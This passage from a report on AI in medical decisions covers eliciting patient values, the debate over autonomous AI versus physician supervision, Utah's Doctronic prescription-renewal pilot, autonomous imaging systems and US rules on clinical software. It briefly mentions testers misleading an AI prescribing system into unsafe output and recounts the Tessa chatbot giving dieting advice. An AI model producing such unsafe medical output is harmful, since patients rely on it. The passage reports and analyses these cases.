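One objection is that the values at stake are the patient's, not the doctor's. Pan and colleagues say that the patient has final authority over such decisions, while the doctor is responsible for explaining the options. If that is right, the argument gives doctors no special claim to decide. It counts equally against a surgeon who chooses surgery without asking the patient and software that does the same.

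Doctors are also often wrong about what patients want. In the *BMJ* in 2012, Albert Mulley and his colleagues cited research in which doctors believed that 71% of women with breast cancer rated keeping their breast as a top priority, when only 7% of the patients did. Families do better, but they are still often wrong. A 2006 review by David Shalowitz and others found that relatives and other representatives correctly predicted patients' treatment preferences 68% of the time.

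AI might be better than doctors at finding out what a patient wants. It can spend an hour on the subject and ask the same question in several ways, and a man may find it easier to tell a program than a doctor that he is afraid of impotence. For people who can no longer speak for themselves, Brian Earp and other ethicists proposed in 2024 that a language model trained on a person's own writing could predict what they would have wanted. They proposed it as a tool for researchers to build and test, so we can't assume it would be more accurate than relatives, who predict correctly 68% of the time.

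Defenders of the argument can reply that people often have no settled preference to discover. They form one while talking, and whoever they talk to can influence it. If AI presented surgery more favourably to a man because his messages sounded anxious, he might mistake the resulting preference for his own. Gourabathina and colleagues' findings on tone make this a realistic worry, although they tested triage. Doctors steer patients too, but a patient or a licensing board can ask a doctor why she described the options as she did.

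The other reply is that predicting someone's choice correctly doesn't give anyone the right to make it. In a study published in 2000, Christina Puchalski and her colleagues asked two groups of seriously ill or elderly patients what should happen if they could no longer decide about resuscitation. Most wanted their family and doctor to decide rather than follow the patient's own stated preferences (71% in one group and 78% in the other). These patients apparently cared about who would decide as well as what the decision would be. An accurate prediction of a patient's wishes would be valuable evidence for a family considering whether to withdraw life support, but the decision would still be the family's.

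Under this argument, therefore, the patient must keep the right to choose, and a person must be accountable for how the options are presented to him, but a doctor doesn't have to draw out his values. AI could talk to the man with prostate cancer at length and write half a page on what matters to him. He is the best person to check it, and he could correct it before discussing the treatments with his doctor.

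### The dispute over doctors who supervise AI

In August 2026, *JAMA*, the American Medical Association's journal, published the essay "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?" The bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel wrote it with the researcher Abe Baker-Butler, the investor Vinod Khosla and his son Neal Khosla, who runs the online care company Curai Health. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) reports that they think AI already surpasses doctors at five cognitive tasks: gathering information from patients, diagnosing, selecting tests, recommending treatment and managing some chronic diseases. They expect autonomous AI to be ready for "some, maybe many" clinical workflows by 2030.

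The table shows some of the evidence. Medical Economics describes the first four studies, which are among those the essay relies on. Emanuel and Baker-Butler cite the urgent care study in a reply to Wachter, and Hindustan Times' *Will AI diagnose your next disease?* reports the emergency department study.

| What AI did | Result | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Interviewed patients in 159 simulated consultations | Judges rated how it drew out patients' complaints favourably in 97%, against 50% for doctors | Actors played the patients |
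| Diagnosed 377 complex cases | Right first time in 60%, against 15.9% for 20 doctors on 302 of them | Someone had already gathered the facts |
| Diagnosed 56 difficult cases on a fixed budget | Right about four times as often as doctors | The doctors had no colleagues, textbooks or internet |
| Adjusted insulin doses by voice | Median of 15 days to the best dose, against more than 56 | Only 32 patients, and one narrow task |
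| Recommended treatment in 461 real online urgent care visits | Better than doctors who had access to its advice | Simple complaints, and the judges knew which advice came from AI |
| Diagnosed 76 real emergency patients from notes | Exact or very close in 67%, against 55% and 50% for two doctors | A lead of about nine patients over the better doctor |

Most of the models in these studies are at least a generation old, so current software would probably do better on a written case. It is harder to say how well it would do with a patient in a clinic. Google's AMIE has now interviewed real primary care patients with urgent concerns. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) found that its diagnoses and treatment plans were of similar overall quality to the doctors', even though it worked only by text and had no access to the patients' records. This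 result is impressive, though more modest than those from studies with actors.

Emanuel and his co-authors claim in their essay that when software is better than doctors, having doctors supervise it makes its results worse. They cite a 2024 analysis of 106 experiments, in which combining people and AI improved the results when people outperformed AI on their own, but the combination did worse than AI alone when AI outperformed people. This makes sense if the doctor and the software have the same facts, since her changes may then introduce more errors than they correct, as with the 1,000 renewals. But she may know about things the software doesn't, such as the stairs in the building of the patient who can't walk on level ground. The claim therefore depends on how well AI can gather the facts by itself.

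Wachter (2026), in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited*, accepts that AI will often beat doctors when given a curated set of facts, and expects it to learn to assemble the facts too. His first response to the essay cited an Oxford study in which AI diagnosed much less accurately when members of the public described a case to it than when it received the written case. Emanuel and Baker-Butler reply that the volunteers were passing on somebody else's symptoms. One turned "the worst headache of my life" into a bad headache, which they think a real patient wouldn't do. Their objection is reasonable, but real patients also leave out things they don't know are important. The man on lisinopril, for example, mentioned his cough only in passing.

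They consider the 461 urgent care visits stronger evidence, because AI interviewed real patients there. Sensible Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine* points out that the software's confidence was too low to make a recommendation in 21% of cases, even though the study covered mostly simple respiratory and urinary complaints. It is good for an autonomous system to hold back when unsure, but a person then has to see about one patient in five. The researchers also didn't know whether the doctors had read the AI's advice before making their own recommendations. If many hadn't, the study provides little evidence about how doctors and AI work together.

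More accurate decisions may also fail to make patients healthier. Ranji, in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, cites a randomised trial in Kenyan primary care clinics, where AI decision support improved how clinicians documented diagnoses and treatment plans but didn't reduce treatment failures. Emanuel agrees that AI needs more testing in real clinics. He told Southwick (2026), in *Ezekiel Emanuel*, that the lack of rules on regulation, liability and payment is holding such studies back.

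Jolene Ackerson, a former physician assistant, disputes the essay in Advisory Board's *AI and physicians*. She writes that more than once in intensive care, the scans and scores showed no change in a patient, but she sensed that something was wrong, and acting on it changed the outcome. Such experiences are a good reason to have someone at the bedside who can raise an alarm, but they don't show how often her instinct was wrong, since false alarms are easier to forget. She also objects that someone has to be accountable when an algorithm gives a wrong answer with high confidence. That is true, but a physician who chose a system and monitors it can be accountable for it without approving each of its decisions.

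Almost everyone in this argument has a stake in it. Neal Khosla runs a company that provides care with AI, and Vinod Khosla has invested in it and in OpenAI. The American Medical Association represents doctors, and Advisory Board belongs to Optum, a large health services company. The insulin trial supports the essay best, because the goal was clear and a blood sugar meter showed within days whether the dose was working. A new diagnosis often has neither a clear goal nor such quick feedback, so the evidence for letting AI take over narrow, measurable tasks is much stronger than the evidence for letting it diagnose alone.

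### When the alternative is no care

Hashem Zikry, an emergency doctor in Los Angeles, argues in the Los Angeles Times that cost and shortages leave most Americans choosing between AI and no care, rather than between AI and a trusted family doctor. He describes patients who run out of an essential drug and can't get a refill, and others whose urinary infections spread to the kidneys because nobody treated them in time. Zikry works for a company that offers care with AI, but patients do face these problems.

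His argument implies that AI should be compared with the care people would otherwise get. If 1,000 people have run out of blood pressure tablets and can't see a doctor for two months, a program that gets 20 renewals wrong would probably still leave the group better off than no program. A rule requiring a doctor to approve every renewal would protect those 20 people only if a doctor were available. Without one, the others would go two months without tablets. Anyone who defends such a rule has to count this harm too, even if nobody can be sued for it.

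AI can also be worse than nothing. *Artificial Intelligence in Eating Disorder Treatment* (Maas, Franssen and colleagues, 2025) recounts what happened to Tessa, a chatbot for preventing eating disorders. The original version gave scripted answers and did well in a randomised trial. After the US National Eating Disorders Association put it on its website, the company running it mistakenly switched on a generative feature. Tessa began to give dieting advice and encourage weight loss, and the association took it down. The association was closing its telephone helpline at the time, so it was partly responsible for the lack of an alternative.

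People without a doctor also have less protection when AI goes wrong. Liu and Liu point out that recovering from a mistake depends on timely monitoring and a person who can step in, both of which poorer patients often lack. The case for using AI to widen access is therefore strongest for tasks where the patient can still reach a clinician if something goes wrong. AI could treat a woman's simple urinary infection and tell her to go to a named clinic if she still had a fever after two days. If no clinic would see her, the same service would be much riskier, though she would also have the most to lose from being refused it. TecnoAndroid describes a future in Wachter's book *A Giant Leap* in which some patients get both doctors and algorithms, and most people get only algorithms. A health system could end up like this if it used AI as a reason to stop training doctors for poor areas.

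The people the argument is meant to help don't always welcome it. In Pew Research Center's survey, lower-income adults were much less willing than higher-income adults to let AI order refills. Australians in discussion groups for *Understanding Public Judgements on Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* valued the information AI could provide, but even its keenest supporters were uncomfortable with AI replacing a health worker's power to decide. One participant's ideal was that "the AI checks the human, the human checks the AI". The nurses in *Intention to Use Large Language Models Among Clinical Nurses in China* accepted AI for repetitive, low-risk text work but rejected it for clinical decisions and emotionally charged conversations.

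These answers mostly compare AI with a clinician. To test Zikry's argument, researchers would have to ask people whether they would take a refill from AI today or see a doctor in two months. Patients' preferences should carry the most weight where the relationship is part of the care, because a conversation with a machine is unlikely to comfort a patient who doesn't want one. They should carry less weight for reading scans, where people might change their minds once they knew how many cancers each arrangement misses. A patient who still wanted a radiologist to read her scan could have the right to ask for one.

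### The American Medical Association's five responsibilities

The week the *JAMA* essay appeared, the association released its framework with the Digital Medicine Society. The American Medical Association's *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (2026) names five enduring responsibilities of physicians:

1. Keep patients' trust through empathy and shared decisions.
2. Use clinical judgment and encourage it in others.
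3. Take the lead as medical practice changes.
4. Act as stewards of technology, so that clinics use it responsibly.
5. Prepare future doctors and keep the profession's expertise alive.

The framework says that it doesn't aim to preserve every task physicians perform today, and it would be nearly useless as a list of tasks. A kind, trusted doctor who approved forty renewals without reading them could believe that she was preserving trust. The third responsibility gives physicians a central part in deciding which work remains theirs, but it doesn't specify which work that should be. Physicians know the work, but they also have a stake in which tasks they keep.

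Three of the responsibilities require a physician to do something. In the framework, clinical judgment includes making decisions that reflect each patient's circumstances, preferences and goals. That clearly covers the choice between cancer treatments. It could also cover every renewal, unless someone decides how much judgment a routine renewal needs. Stewardship includes stepping in when technology fails an individual patient, which a doctor can do only if she hears about the failure and has the time and authority to act.

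Training future doctors is another reason to keep some tasks with people, separate from any benefit to the patient being treated. Physicians should keep the independent expertise they need to supervise AI, so a hospital might have trainees read some scans that AI could read as well or better. Patients would need protection from the trainees' mistakes, perhaps by having the software read the same scans afterwards.

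In Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), John Whyte, the association's chief executive, defends the physician's role more broadly, saying that doctors have to be in the loop and that simply performing a diagnostic test isn't the practice of medicine. His second point weakens the first, because if performing a test isn't practising medicine, the association has less reason to object when AI does it alone.

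The Digital Medicine Society's *Defining the Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* calls the framework an initial direction and leaves the detailed roles for later work. A clinic applying it to the lisinopril program could start by choosing a physician to be told about every patient with a new symptom, and giving her time to call them. It could also have trainees write some renewals from the record themselves, so that the clinic still has someone who can recognise a bad renewal in ten years.

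## What has happened where AI acts without a clinician's prior approval?

Utah agreed to let an AI chatbot renew prescriptions for 192 drugs, including lisinopril. The state's pilot is the first known attempt in the United States to have AI renew prescriptions without a doctor approving each one. For at least the first seven months, however, a doctor checked every renewal before it reached a pharmacy, contrary to the impression some early reports gave. AI has a longer record of acting without prior approval in three narrower jobs: screening the eyes of people with diabetes, reporting normal chest X-rays and assessing moles.

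### What Utah agreed to

In 2024 Utah's legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can relax state rules for a limited time so that companies can test AI. Doctronic, a company with a free health chatbot and $39 video visits with doctors, applied to use its software for prescription renewals. The office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms. The office, the company and the state's licensing division all signed it in October 2025, despite the word "draft" in the title.

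Using software to authorise a renewal would ordinarily count as practising without a licence. The licensing division promised to take no action over this for 12 months, provided Doctronic kept to the agreement. It also promised not to discipline a Doctronic doctor merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal that AI had authorised, if the doctor had no direct contact with the patient. Other laws still apply to Doctronic, and a patient who is harmed can still sue.

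The software may renew a drug for 30, 60 or 90 days if a clinician has already prescribed it. It may not start a drug, change a dose or renew controlled substances. The list of drugs covers high blood pressure, asthma, depression, contraception and much else. The man on lisinopril would go through these steps:

1. He creates an account and proves his identity through an outside service. He acknowledges that he is dealing with AI and can complain to the state.
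2. He photographs his prescription label or pill bottle. The software checks that the name is his and reads the drug and dose.
3. The software looks him up in Surescripts, a national network of prescription records. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, it passes the case to a doctor licensed in Utah.
4. It asks what he takes the drug for, whether it is working, and about side effects, other drugs, allergies, recent illness and blood tests.
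5. If his answers fit its guidelines, it approves the renewal. If they don't, or if he asks for a person, a doctor takes over.
6. The pharmacist sees that AI produced the renewal and can refer it back to a Doctronic doctor.

The chatbot does better than his own clinic in one respect, because it asks about side effects every time, which the doctor with forty renewals never did. But this check depends on his answer. He may not think his cough has anything to do with his tablets, and the software has no access to the message in which he mentioned it.

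It can't normally see the rest of his record either. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) lists what a pharmacy record may lack, including laboratory results, blood pressure readings, new diagnoses and notes from a hospital stay. If a hospital doctor had stopped his lisinopril last week, the prescription could still look active.

### How the doctors' review is meant to shrink

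The signed agreement for Utah's AI prescription refill pilot sets out three phases. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will check 10% of cases in the second phase, while other accounts describe the software as working without oversight after 250 renewals.

| Phase | Patients | What a doctor reviews |
|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
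| Two | The next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| Three | All later patients | 5% to 10% of renewals each month |

Sampling therefore belongs to phase three. In phase two a doctor still looks at everything, but the patient may already have taken the tablets.

The state has since changed the threshold. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medicines now moves to phase two only after 250 prescriptions in that group, and the office must approve the move. (*AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, in Becker's Hospital Review, had described a threshold for each class of medicine as early as January.) The change is a clear improvement because, under the signed terms, 250 patients renewing hay fever sprays and cholesterol tablets could have moved blood thinners to phase two.

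Even so, 250 renewals is a small sample for finding rare errors. If doctors reviewed 250 renewals and found no dangerous mistake, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 12 in 1,000. Another 1,000 renewals without a dangerous mistake would lower that upper limit to about 2.4 in 1,000. Much of the safety testing would therefore take place in phase two, on patients whose renewals no doctor had checked in advance.

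### The medical board's call for suspension

Utah's Medical Licensing Board, which advises the licensing division, learned of the pilot only after it had started. Its members complained to Zach Boyd, the head of the AI office, at their March 2026 meeting. KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* reports that the board's chair, Alan Smith, feared that nothing would happen "until we have some deaths". Some members thought that refilling prescriptions without seeing the patient amounted to practising medicine without a licence.

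The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) later formally called for the programme to be suspended at once, pending discussion. Its letter is dated 20 April, though an Associated Press story carried by KSL places the call in March. The board argued that every refill requires a fresh clinical decision about the dose, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works. Without that decision, patients may stay for years on a treatment that no longer suits them.

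The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), officials noted that 11 of the board's 14 members had signed, and complained that they had acted outside a public meeting. The officials said they were continuing the pilot mainly because a doctor was reviewing every renewal, so it already met the standard of care. They added that medical professionals had examined the plan before launch, and invited the board to look at the data as it arrived.

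The state's reason holds only for phase one, but the board objected to what the pilot would do in later phases. The state will need a different argument when phase two begins.

As a partial comparison, the state's May memorandum points out that busy clinics already work through queues of refill requests with little individual review, and that pharmacists in most states can give an emergency refill when they can't reach the prescriber. But an emergency refill is a stopgap, and poor practice elsewhere is a weak standard for a new service. The memorandum acknowledges that the comparison is limited, because a patient's past records matter most in long-term illness.

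Even so, it advised against requiring access to full records. About 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, and a requirement could shut out the people who most need an easier way to renew their drugs. It recommended instead that Doctronic encourage patients to link their records or take a free telehealth visit, and that the company record why any patients decline. One of its reasons, again, was that a doctor reviewed every renewal in phase one.

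Another was that the list already left out drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. This is doubtful, because the list included levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone that doctors adjust using blood tests, and lisinopril, which can raise potassium to dangerous levels. The memorandum also set out extra safeguards for riskier drugs. For certain blood thinners, for example, the software would screen for signs of bleeding before each renewal, and the patient would have to see a physician at around 90 days.

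The state has since removed flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, and butalbital, a headache drug, from the list. It has also set up a working group with the board. Other doctors' organisations remained uneasy, and the American College of Physicians (2026) wrote to the board in June urging it to press for strong safeguards.

### What the first five months showed

In May the state published results from phase one. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a doctor. Reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, for the rest. A second doctor then reviewed those cases. At least one of the two doctors approved 97% of the recommended renewals, according to Fierce Healthcare.

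Out of 1,000 requests, the software would recommend 720 renewals. The first doctor would question about 65 of them, and about 22 would remain unapproved after a second doctor's review. The software would refer the other 280 requests to doctors, who would consider about 87 of those referrals overly cautious. Boyd's office regarded this caution as appropriate for a new system, and waiting for a doctor is usually safer than getting the wrong drug.

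These figures are less reassuring than they look. Doctronic's own doctors reviewed the renewals, though the state has begun an independent check. The doctors judged each renewal on the information the software had gathered. If the man on lisinopril hadn't mentioned his cough, the doctor would have approved the renewal, and the state would have counted that as agreement. The second doctor saw only the cases where the first had disagreed with the software, so the second review could raise the agreement rate but not lower it.

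Utah set a stricter standard in its later pilot with Legion Health. Doctors must agree with the AI in more than 98% of the first 250 cases and more than 99% of the next 1,000, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. Doctronic would fail the first test whether doctors agreed with its AI 91% or 97% of the time. Its agreement with the state lists this rate as a metric but sets no minimum.

A request for more information doesn't mean the patient was in danger. About three months in, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents, and Doctronic had rated none of the disagreements above "minor-to-moderate" risk. Outside testers have deliberately misled an AI prescribing system into producing unsafe output, though the state thinks harm to ordinary users of its pilot is unlikely. But three months is a short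 time to notice a failing kidney, and a patient whose condition slowly worsened might never connect the decline with a prescription renewal.

The office also had no robust evidence of benefit, on which the case for the pilot depends. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that 125,000 Americans die each year because they don't take their medicines as prescribed, and he attributed about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting prescriptions filled. That 30% includes people who can't afford their drugs, and faster renewals won't help them. The state could learn more by checking pharmacy records to see whether Doctronic's patients go without tablets less often than similar patients who renew in the usual way.

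### The objections from federal law

The sharpest legal criticism comes from Sara Gerke of the University of Illinois, Glenn Cohen of Harvard Law School and Ravi Parikh of Emory University, who argue in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that a state can waive its own rules but not federal ones. In Technology Networks' *Autonomous AI Prescription Renewals Raise Clinical and Legal Concerns*, Gerke describes two problems.

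One legal question is whether the software is a medical device. If it is, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) would typically have to review it before anyone used it on patients, even in a pilot, and the FDA doesn't appear to have done so. Another is whether AI can authorise a refill at all. Federal law requires authorisation by a practitioner "licensed by law", which Gerke reads as a human. A bill in Congress, the Healthy Technology Act of 2025, would allow AI to prescribe under certain conditions, which suggests that current law does not.

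The company and the state have only partly answered this. Doctronic's executives consider their software part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate, but wouldn't tell the Associated Press whether they had asked the FDA for permission. Boyd told Politico that Utah would handle its own part and leave the FDA to work out its position. The state also says a licensed physician approves every refill, either directly or through a protocol physicians set for the AI.

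The protocol argument matters most for phase two. While a doctor approves each renewal, Gerke's second problem is small, because a licensed person has authorised it. Once the software sends renewals by itself, the size of that problem depends on whether a doctor can authorise thousands of them in advance. Nurses already give insulin this way under a hospital's protocol, but they are also licensed and can withhold a dose.

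The FDA has not intervened so far. It told Politico in January that the pilot fell outside its purview, and told the Associated Press in July that it had authorised no AI chatbots. Gerke thinks the pilot might be breaking federal law and that the FDA may choose not to act, which would leave patients unprotected by either regulator.

Her clinical objections are more modest. She and her co-authors accept that automatic renewal could help some patients take their medicines, but people also stop taking them because of side effects, cost or complicated instructions. Patients' health changes, and she considers drugs that need individual doses too dangerous to include. The state replies that the software asks about changes, passes complicated cases to a doctor and requires patients to see a clinician at regular intervals. Whether these safeguards are enough depends on how often patients leave out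 something important, which the published agreement rates don't measure.

### Who answers for a Utah renewal

Every renewal carries the name of a physician the company employs. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy describes her as an accountable practitioner and says the licensing standards for such professionals are unchanged. This is hard to reconcile with the signed agreement, in which the licensing division promised not to discipline her merely for letting her name be used.

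Suppose that in phase two the man doesn't mention his swollen lips, AI renews his lisinopril, and he ends up on a ventilator. The named physician may never have seen his answers. She could explain the protocol, but she would have had no reason of her own for giving this patient this drug. He would know whom to write to, but she could offer little of the accountability that patients usually expect from the doctor named on a prescription.

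He would have a better chance of compensation. In May the state found that Doctronic's terms of service denied any liability for malpractice and capped claims at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. At $4 a renewal, the cap would have been $200, even for four days on a ventilator. The state told the company to remove the disclaimer and now bars participants from broadly disclaiming liability for medical harm. Participants must also carry malpractice insurance that covers AI or insure themselves, though self-insurance protects a patient only if the company still has money when he wins.

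### Later pilots and the position in late 2026

Legion's agreement followed in March 2026. Its chatbot renews prescriptions for a short list of psychiatric drugs, such as common antidepressants, and must hand the patient over to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, pregnancy or severe side effects. A third company, August AI, has a refill pilot.

Two other pilots go further. Nolla Health's software may diagnose mild acne and treat it with approved creams and gels, and Expect Fitness may assess patients and give them physiotherapy exercises. Michelle Mello of Stanford had warned in *JAMA Health Forum* of "scope creep", in which a vendor substantially changes its product once people have accepted it. Utah has expanded its pilots more openly, through separate agreements. Still, the state allowed AI to make a diagnosis, not just renew a clinician's prescriptions, before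 it had published any results from phase two of the first pilot. Acne is at least a cautious place to start, because patients can see whether the cream is working.

Doctronic's first 12-month term ended in October 2026. The state may grant up to two one-year extensions, but its published guidance described renewal as undecided and not automatic. Pavelle hopes eventually to add injectable drugs, including some for diabetes.

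### Eyes, chest X-rays and moles

The oldest of the three imaging systems, IDx-DR, checks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. The FDA authorised it in 2018, and its maker, Digital Diagnostics, now sells it as LumineticsCore. A staff member at an ordinary clinic photographs the patient's eyes. The software then either refers the patient to an eye specialist or advises another test in 12 months, and no doctor reads the photographs first.

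Michael Abràmoff, who founded the company, and his colleagues tested it on 900 people at ten US primary care sites. It detected 87% of people with more than mild retinopathy and cleared 91% of those without it. At those rates, if 100 of 1,000 patients had more than mild retinopathy, it would miss 13 of them and send about 80 patients who did not have it to a specialist.

A referral helps only if the patient goes. In a 2024 trial, Risa Wolf and colleagues offered 164 young people with diabetes either an AI eye test at their clinic or the usual referral. Everyone in the AI group had the test, while only 22% of the others had an eye examination within six months. But of the 25 whose AI result was abnormal, nine did not see a specialist within six months.

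Oxipit, a Lithuanian company, obtained European certification for ChestLink in 2022. The software reports a chest X-ray by itself only when it rates the image as very likely to be normal, and leaves the rest to a radiologist. In a Danish study of 1,529 patients, Louis Plesner and colleagues found that it flagged 1,090 of 1,100 abnormal images. The radiologists' original reports had caught only about 72% of them, though many of the findings they left out were minor. Because the threshold is so high, ChestLink cleared only 120 of the 429 normal images, which would have reduced radiologists' reading by about 8%.

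DERM, an AI system from Skin Analytics, assesses magnified photographs of moles and other marks from patients in England with suspected skin cancer. It can discharge patients whose marks look harmless and sends the others to a dermatologist. In 2025 the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service in England, recommended its use for three years while hospitals gather more evidence, particularly on black and brown skin.

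The company reports that more than 99% of the marks DERM clears are free of cancer. That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because most patients don't have cancer. If 60 in 1,000 had it, a program that cleared everybody would be right 94% of the time. If exactly 99% of DERM's clearances were correct, five of every 500 people sent home would have cancer.

| System | Decides alone | Passes to a person | Who bears liability | Position in 2026 |
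|---|---|---|---|---|
| LumineticsCore | Whether to refer a patient with diabetes | Patients with signs of disease or unusable photographs | The maker accepts it for the software's performance and carries insurance | FDA authorisation has no end date, and Medicare has paid for such tests since 2021 |
| ChestLink | That a chest X-ray is normal | Every other X-ray | National law divides it between hospital and maker | Sold under its European certification |
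| DERM | That a mark on the skin is harmless | Suspicious or unclear marks | Patients would usually claim against the hospital trust | In the second year of NICE's three-year recommendation |
| Doctronic | Nothing without prior review in phase one. From phase two, renewal of a listed drug. | Complicated cases and patients who ask | The company, through insurance or its own funds | First term over, with an extension for the state to decide |

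### Where prescription renewal differs

Each of the three imaging systems addresses one question about a defined group of patients and refers uncertain cases to a person. Doctronic can also refer patients to a doctor, and its patients already have a prescription. But its task is far broader, since it must detect when any of nearly 200 drugs is no longer suitable.

Automated prescription renewals are harder to check than automated retinopathy screening. An eye photograph contains nearly everything needed to find retinopathy, and specialists can look at it again years later to see whether the software was right. The facts that should stop a prescription renewal may be in a hospital record, in a message or only in the patient's memory. Researchers can compare the software with a doctor who saw the same answers from the patient, but both may be wrong because they lack the same fact.

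LumineticsCore also had to pass a trial of its actual task before the FDA authorised it. When Utah approved Doctronic, the company's published evidence was its own scientists' study of how well the software diagnosed 500 telehealth patients. Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania told the Associated Press that the state should have demanded data on refills before the launch. Phase one is a reasonable way to collect such data, provided someone outside the company judges it and some of the reviewers can see the patient's full record.

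The drugs differ too. A hay fever spray is fairly similar to the imaging cases, because the patient knows whether it works and a mistaken renewal does little harm. Lisinopril is less like them, because the man can report a cough if the chatbot asks, but only a blood test would show that his potassium is rising.

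## Where do laws and professional bodies draw the line now?

Utah had to promise not to enforce part of its licensing law before a company could test software that renews lisinopril prescriptions without a doctor's approval. In most other places, such renewals would be illegal. But almost everywhere, a doctor may approve a renewal that software has prepared, and few rules specify how closely the doctor must check it first.

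Lawmakers and professional bodies draw the line in four ways: by whether a clinician can check the software's reasoning, by the task, by who may hold the role of clinician, and by how much oversight people must keep. Most of these rules make a named person accountable. Fewer give that person a real chance to check the software's work, and almost none ensure that the person does so.

### Software that a clinician can check

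Medical software in the United States can count as a medical device, and its maker may then have to show the FDA evidence before selling it. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress exempted decision support that meets four conditions. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency reads them:

1. The software doesn't analyse medical images, or signals and patterns such as a heart tracing or continuous glucose readings.
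2. It works from medical information of the kind clinicians discuss, such as symptoms, single test results and guidelines.
3. It gives recommendations to a health care professional and doesn't replace or direct her judgement.
4. It enables her to "independently review the basis" for each recommendation, so that she doesn't rely primarily on the software.

Software that fails any of the four criteria is a device. If it meets them all, the maker can sell it without FDA review, so a clinician has to check its advice instead. The exemption therefore covers only software for health care professionals, which the FDA says includes nurses, pharmacists and technologists as well as doctors. Software that gives the same advice to a patient is a device. Utah's software could not rely on the exemption in phase two either, because no clinician would review the basis for a renewal beforehand.

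Small changes can move a program across this line. The FDA doesn't intend to regulate a program that predicts a patient's future risk of heart trouble from his weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. If the same program predicts his risk for the next 24 hours, it is a device, because clinicians who must act fast are unlikely to have time to check it and are more prone to automation bias. A program may summarise a radiologist's report on a scan, but it becomes a device if it analyses the scan itself. Software that rates photographs of moles is also a device, however well it explains its ratings.

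Two of the FDA's examples show how much explanation the fourth condition requires. One program ranks cancer drugs using published studies. It gives the doctor the full reports, explains how it selected them and identifies the studies that best match her patient, so it can be exempt. Another ranks depression treatments in much the same way but doesn't provide the full reports, so the FDA considers it a device. The FDA also denies the exemption to a program that suggests follow-up after a mammogram, partly because the doctor can't tell which facts about the patient influenced its suggestions, even though its maker trained it on 100,000 cases.

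To qualify for the exemption, software must therefore give the doctor something closer to the reasons that Kempt and Nagel wanted from a colleague, and a track record isn't enough. Opaque software with a good track record can still reach patients if its maker satisfies the FDA. This division of labour is sensible because a regulator can examine results from thousands of patients, while a doctor is better placed to compare the software's reasons with her own patient's case.

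The lisinopril program is a borderline case. It uses ordinary blood pressure readings and a list of drugs, so it meets the first two conditions. But it presents one finished renewal, and the FDA treats software that outputs a specific treatment as failing the third. In January 2026 the agency said it would not enforce its requirements when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. That might cover a renewal for a man who is well. Once he has a cough, switching the drug or waiting a week is also reasonable, so offering only a renewal makes the choice for the doctor.

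The fourth condition is harder for the program to meet. The FDA recommends that software show the clinician what is known and unknown about the patient, including missing data, and that its recommendations not rest on inputs that omit material information. A maker who followed this advice would put a notice beside every renewal saying that the program had not used the patient's messages, so the doctor would at least know to check them.

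However, the exemption depends on how the maker intends clinicians to use the software, and clinics can use it differently. The FDA's examples of exempt programs assume that the professional will have "sufficient time and training" to assess the basis for the recommendations. The FDA excludes software for urgent decisions because clinicians wouldn't have enough time. A doctor who has to approve forty renewals between two appointments doesn't have enough time either, but her workload doesn't make the software a medical device. The exemption relies on her checking the recommendations, and nobody finds out whether she does.

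The FDA has been moving towards a broader exemption. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), critics of the 2022 guidance, including the present chairman of the Senate's health committee, argued that it added conditions Congress had not written. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, report that the FDA issued the revision without asking for public comment, which they call unusual for changes of this size. The commissioner said he wanted to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". The guidance isn't binding, but makers plan around it, and every program it leaves unregulated depends more heavily on the clinician to check it.

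### Tasks that legislators reserve for people

Illinois has one of the clearest bans by task. Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0054* concerns therapy and took effect when it became law, on 1 August 2025 according to the state's record of the bill, Illinois General Assembly's *HB1806* (2025). A therapist may not let AI do any of four things:

- make "independent therapeutic decisions"
- interact directly with clients in therapeutic communication, which includes offering them reassurance or empathy
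- generate recommendations or treatment plans "without review and approval" by the therapist
- detect emotions or mental states.

AI may still schedule appointments, handle bills and prepare notes, but a therapist must get the client's written consent before using it to record or transcribe a session. The therapist "maintains full responsibility" for whatever the software produces. The state can fine offenders up to $10,000 per violation.

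The ban on detecting emotions applies however good the software is, even if it would notice that a client was suicidal when the therapist had not. The rule on treatment plans requires prior review, but the law doesn't define review. A therapist who approved a plan without reading it would seem to break the law, but the state would struggle to prove it from a record that showed only her approval.

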